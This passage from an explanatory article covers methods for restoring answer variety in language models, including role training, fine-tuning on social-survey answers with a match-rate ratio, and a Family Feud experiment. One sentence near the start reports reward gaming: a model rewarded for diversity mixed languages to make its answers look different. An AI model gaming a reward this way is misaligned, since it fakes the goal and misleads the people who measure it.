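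Telling the untrained model to play numbered roles produced much less variety, so the training mattered. Rewarding only diversity produced the most variety but very poor answers. Without a penalty for switching languages, the model sometimes made its answers look different by mixing languages. *PRISM* (2026) also trains a model to vary its answers on request, and reports that this preserves variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

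Roles would let a company offer varied answers where people want them and keep answers consistent elsewhere. A person would still see only one answer unless the product used several roles. The published tests cover only models with eight or nine billion parameters, which are smaller than the models behind popular assistants.

### Imitating varied people

Further SFT can also restore variety if the examples come from a varied group. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this with answers to three large social surveys. To measure variety, it divides the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's do. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices.

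Suppose 30% of people compared time to a river and the rest were evenly split among seven other images. Two people chosen at random would then give the same image 16% of the time. If a model chose the river in 80% of its answers and a thief in the other 20%, two of its answers would match 68% of the time, which is 4.25 times the human rate. Calculating this ratio requires human answers, which are hard to collect for open-ended requests but plentiful for survey questions.

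Before the extra training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of human variety on all three surveys. With fewer examples, the model that had started closest to human variety got worse on one survey, rising to a ratio of 2.2 before recovering. On programming problems, two models began with more variety than human programmers, and training on human solutions reduced it towards the human level.

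A model can have the right amount of variety, and so a ratio of 1, while giving the wrong answers. For example, it could score 1 by choosing a thief exactly as often as people chose a river. The experiments also used models with two to four billion parameters and tested them on the same kind of task they had trained on.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) shows that such training can affect other tasks. Jo trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people questions such as what people read besides books. The model's answers moved somewhat closer to people's, even on new questions. But about a third of its short stories now broke off early, and it wrote about a girl in a village more often than before.

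The retrained model told more varied jokes than the original, which had mostly told one type. But the new jokes usually stopped before the punchline, probably because the training answers were only a few words long. Training on full-length human stories and jokes might avoid this, but Jo's experiment didn't include any.
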